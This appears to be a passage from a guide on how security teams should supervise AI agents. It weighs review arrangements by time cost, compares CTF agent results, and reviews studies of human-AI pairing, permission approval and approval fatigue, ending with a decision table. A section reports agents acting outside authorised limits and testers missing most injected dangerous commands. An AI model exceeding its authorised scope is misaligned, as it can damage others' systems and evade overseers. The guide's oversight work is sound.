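| Arrangement | Analyst's time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step, at 15 seconds each | 38 minutes | The analyst stops reading and approves by habit |
| Watch the whole run | 28 minutes | The analyst's attention drifts |
| Approve a plan and look in twice, at 2 minutes each time | 14 minutes | The agent goes wrong between visits |
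| Review only the result | 8 minutes | The analyst discovers a wrong turn at the end, or never learns of a harmful action that left no trace in the report |

Reviewing only the result looks cheapest, but the table assumes that every run succeeds. If the agent takes a wrong turn early on, the analyst checks a worthless report before starting again. Looking in during the run can prevent this, but a supervisor may also interrupt a run that was going well. If the final check catches every bad report, looking in saves time when

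*e* × *d* × *c* > *k* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *g*

where *e* is the chance of a wrong turn, *d* the share of wrong turns that the supervisor notices, *c* the time needed to check the report, *k* the time spent looking in, *f* the chance of disrupting a good run, and *g* the time lost when that happens.

Suppose 30% of runs take a wrong turn, looking in on a run takes 6 minutes, a needless interruption wastes 15, and the final report takes 40 minutes to check. A supervisor who notices 80% of wrong turns and disrupts 5% of good runs saves an average of 9.6 minutes of checking per run and loses 6.5 to looking in and needless interruptions. One who notices 30% and disrupts 30% saves 3.6 minutes and loses 9.2, so the team would be faster if that person waited for the result. If the report took only 8 minutes to check, even the better supervisor would lose time by looking in.

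### Twelve agents without supervisors

Tang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three models, on the 17 challenges from their campus competition. The best of the 12 configurations, a commercial security agent using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours of running time and about $95 in model fees. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, which would have placed it third.

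The number of challenges solved varied widely:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent's design mattered about as much as the model, although Tang and colleagues call the model the dominant bottleneck. The Cybench agent with the best model solved three challenges, the same number as the commercial agent with the worst model. The two strongest agents could install tools and type commands directly. The NYU and Cybench agents were built for CTFs, but they had fixed or unfamiliar tools and struggled when a challenge needed something else. A team whose agent keeps failing should check the agent's tools before blaming the model or the supervisor.

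The agents did relatively well in forensics, the subject closest to a SOC's investigations. Their solve rate on forensics challenges averaged about 11 percentage points higher than the human teams'. The paper reports a gap of nearly 45 points, but that figure is roughly the sum of the gaps on four challenges. In reverse engineering, the agents trailed the human teams by an average of 3.5 points.

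The comparison with people unfairly favors the agents in several ways. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time. For Claude Code, the researchers tried six versions of the instructions and reported the results of the best one. The developers of the commercial agent ran it themselves, on a 64-core server.

The times aren't equivalent either. Tang and colleagues added up the agents' running time, while the human teams' 24 hours included meals and sleep. The four hours also seem to leave out much of the time spent on failures, though the $95 includes their cost. Judging by the paper's averages for each subject, the best agent ran for nearly 15 hours across all 17 challenges. By the same averages, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 took about 3.9 hours and $57 for all of them, so it was probably better value despite scoring 300 points less.

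The most important difference is that the people in the study had a chat assistant and typically had to run its commands themselves, while the agents had direct access to tools. Some of the agents' advantage may come from that access rather than from working unsupervised. The human scoreboard also includes competitors outside the study, whose use of AI the researchers didn't log. A fair test of supervision would compare an agent working alone with the same agent used by randomly chosen participants.

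### Whether weak supervisors should step back

These results may mean that people who can't judge an agent's work should leave it alone until it finishes. Most human teams scored below the best agents, and participants rejected few of the assistant's commands anyway. RAND's later test suggests the same, since Sperisen and colleagues needed a person only to deal with hung processes.

The other reading is that a few well-informed interventions work better than either constant supervision or none. Tang and colleagues favour this reading because human guidance helped the best agent solve two challenges it had failed alone. But the agent's developers ran those attempts, so the results are weak evidence of how well an ordinary analyst would do.

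Usage data give some idea of how much a supervisor needs to know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, rather than their programming skill. An accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation script must do would count as an expert.

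On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's instruction typically led the agent to take about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts also got better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, while the other groups gave up on 5% to 7%.

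Most of the benefit of expertise came from basic competence. Across all sessions, novices had a confirmed success rate of 15%, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. If the same holds in security, a team doesn't need its most senior analyst to supervise every agent.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A competent person can therefore be rated a novice because the session went badly. Anthropic compared similar kinds of tasks, but that doesn't remove this problem.

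The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a novice who steps back during the run can still set a time limit, run a prepared test on the result and ask a colleague about anything that fails. The novice should avoid steering the agent by guesswork or approving work that nobody competent has checked.

### When a person and an AI outperform both

Researchers have studied the same question in many other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

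*g* = (mean score of the pair − mean score of the better member) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. If *g* is negative, the better member would have done better alone.

The average was −0.23, so most teams that cared only about the measured result should have used either the person or the AI alone. The pairs still beat people working alone by 0.64, so a study that compares analysts with and without an assistant can report a clear gain even if the assistant would have done better by itself.

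The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. People were right 81% of the time when classifying photographs of birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the pair. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the pair. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, although they did not test this directly.

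Alert triage resembles the tasks on which human-AI pairs did badly. The average effect was −0.27 when participants chose between fixed options, as an analyst does between "malicious" and "benign". It was 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image, though that figure was not significantly different from zero. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how many SOCs use an assistant.

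Most of those experiments predate current language models, but newer ones have similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure is based on much less evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

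Pairs of a person and an AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments could explain this, and the researchers treat it as an idea for further testing. In a SOC, the agent could collect the records while the analyst asks the employee about a trip, instead of both judging the same alert.

These averages also give every mistake equal weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they catch an error that would let an intruder stay in the network.

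A team can test whether analyst review improves an agent's verdicts by using closed tickets whose answers it knows. Suppose the agent alone gets 90 of 100 right, analysts alone get 80, and analysts who see the agent's verdict get 86. This could mean that the analysts corrected three of the agent's mistakes and overruled seven correct verdicts. For that type of ticket, the team should probably let the agent's verdict stand and spend the analysts' time elsewhere, unless the three corrected mistakes included a serious intrusion. If analysts who saw the verdict got 94 right instead, review would be improving the verdicts, and the team could decide whether the improvement was worth the time.

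### How experienced users approve and interrupt

People who use agents a lot tend to approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people new to Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

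Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the run and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some people may simply have taken a while to change the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which probably includes some unproductive loops. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. Telling the agent to stop and ask when a record is missing may therefore reduce the supervision it needs, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not always stop at the right moments.

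Requiring approval for every step seems to be a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test by Anthropic is more worrying. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and testers stopped it in only 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Automated screening stopped 89%. Anthropic was promoting that screening as a replacement for manual approval, so an independent test would be useful.

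A plan is easier to judge than a series of separate requests because it shows what the steps are meant to do together. In the planning mode Anthropic describes, the user can edit and approve the whole plan before anything happens and still intervene later. For the Costa sign-in, an analyst could see at once that a plan would search the wrong hour, which is hard to notice in the twelfth of 40 requests.

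Developers seem to want agents to check in at selected points. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%).

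Developers who reviewed code closely were not reliably careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

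Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom an agent had, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If analysts behave the same way, two of them may supervise the same kind of alert quite differently, so a team should set the level of supervision for each type of task in advance.

Supervising agents can be tiring even when they save work. Half of the respondents said that agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These are self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing suspicious or careless ones. Still, a manager who assigns one analyst to several agents should consider how demanding the supervision is as well as how long it takes.

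### Keeping agents within their authorised scope

Besides saving time, supervision helps keep an agent within authorised limits. A security team has permission to examine only certain systems in certain ways, and an agent that goes further can damage someone else's systems or break the law, even if it gets the right answer. Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted outside authorised limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of such incidents, in which agents trying to complete a task took steps the user had not intended.

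A supervisor who reviews only the result will often miss this, because a correct report may not show what the agent did to produce it. Even a well-informed supervisor who checks twice may miss a single action between the checks. The team should therefore enforce the limits through the agent's permissions and keep a record of its actions that the agent can't change. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

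### A decision table

How closely to supervise the agent depends on whether the team can undo its actions, how easily the team can check the result, and whether the supervisor knows this kind of work. An action is reversible if the team can quickly restore things to how they were, with little loss. Searching logs is reversible because it changes nothing. Sending data outside the company is not, and neither is disabling Costa's account if that makes her miss a payment deadline.

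One ticket can fall under several rows. The agent might search Costa's sign-in records unsupervised and then need an analyst's approval to disable her account. For every row, the team should limit the agent's permissions and set a stop rule.

| Can the team undo the actions? | Is the result easy to check? | Does the supervisor know the work? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Let the agent finish, then check the result |
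| Yes | Yes | No | Let the agent finish, run a prepared test, and pass failures to a colleague |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve the plan, look in at set points, then check the evidence |
| Yes | No | No | Ask a knowledgeable colleague to approve the plan and check the result |
| No | Yes | Yes | Let the agent prepare the action, check its grounds, then approve or refuse it |
| No | Yes | No | Let the agent prepare the action and run the test, but leave approval to a qualified colleague |
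| No | No | Yes | Approve the plan and each irreversible action, with a second person for the most serious ones |
| No | No | No | Withhold permission for the action and hand the task to someone qualified |
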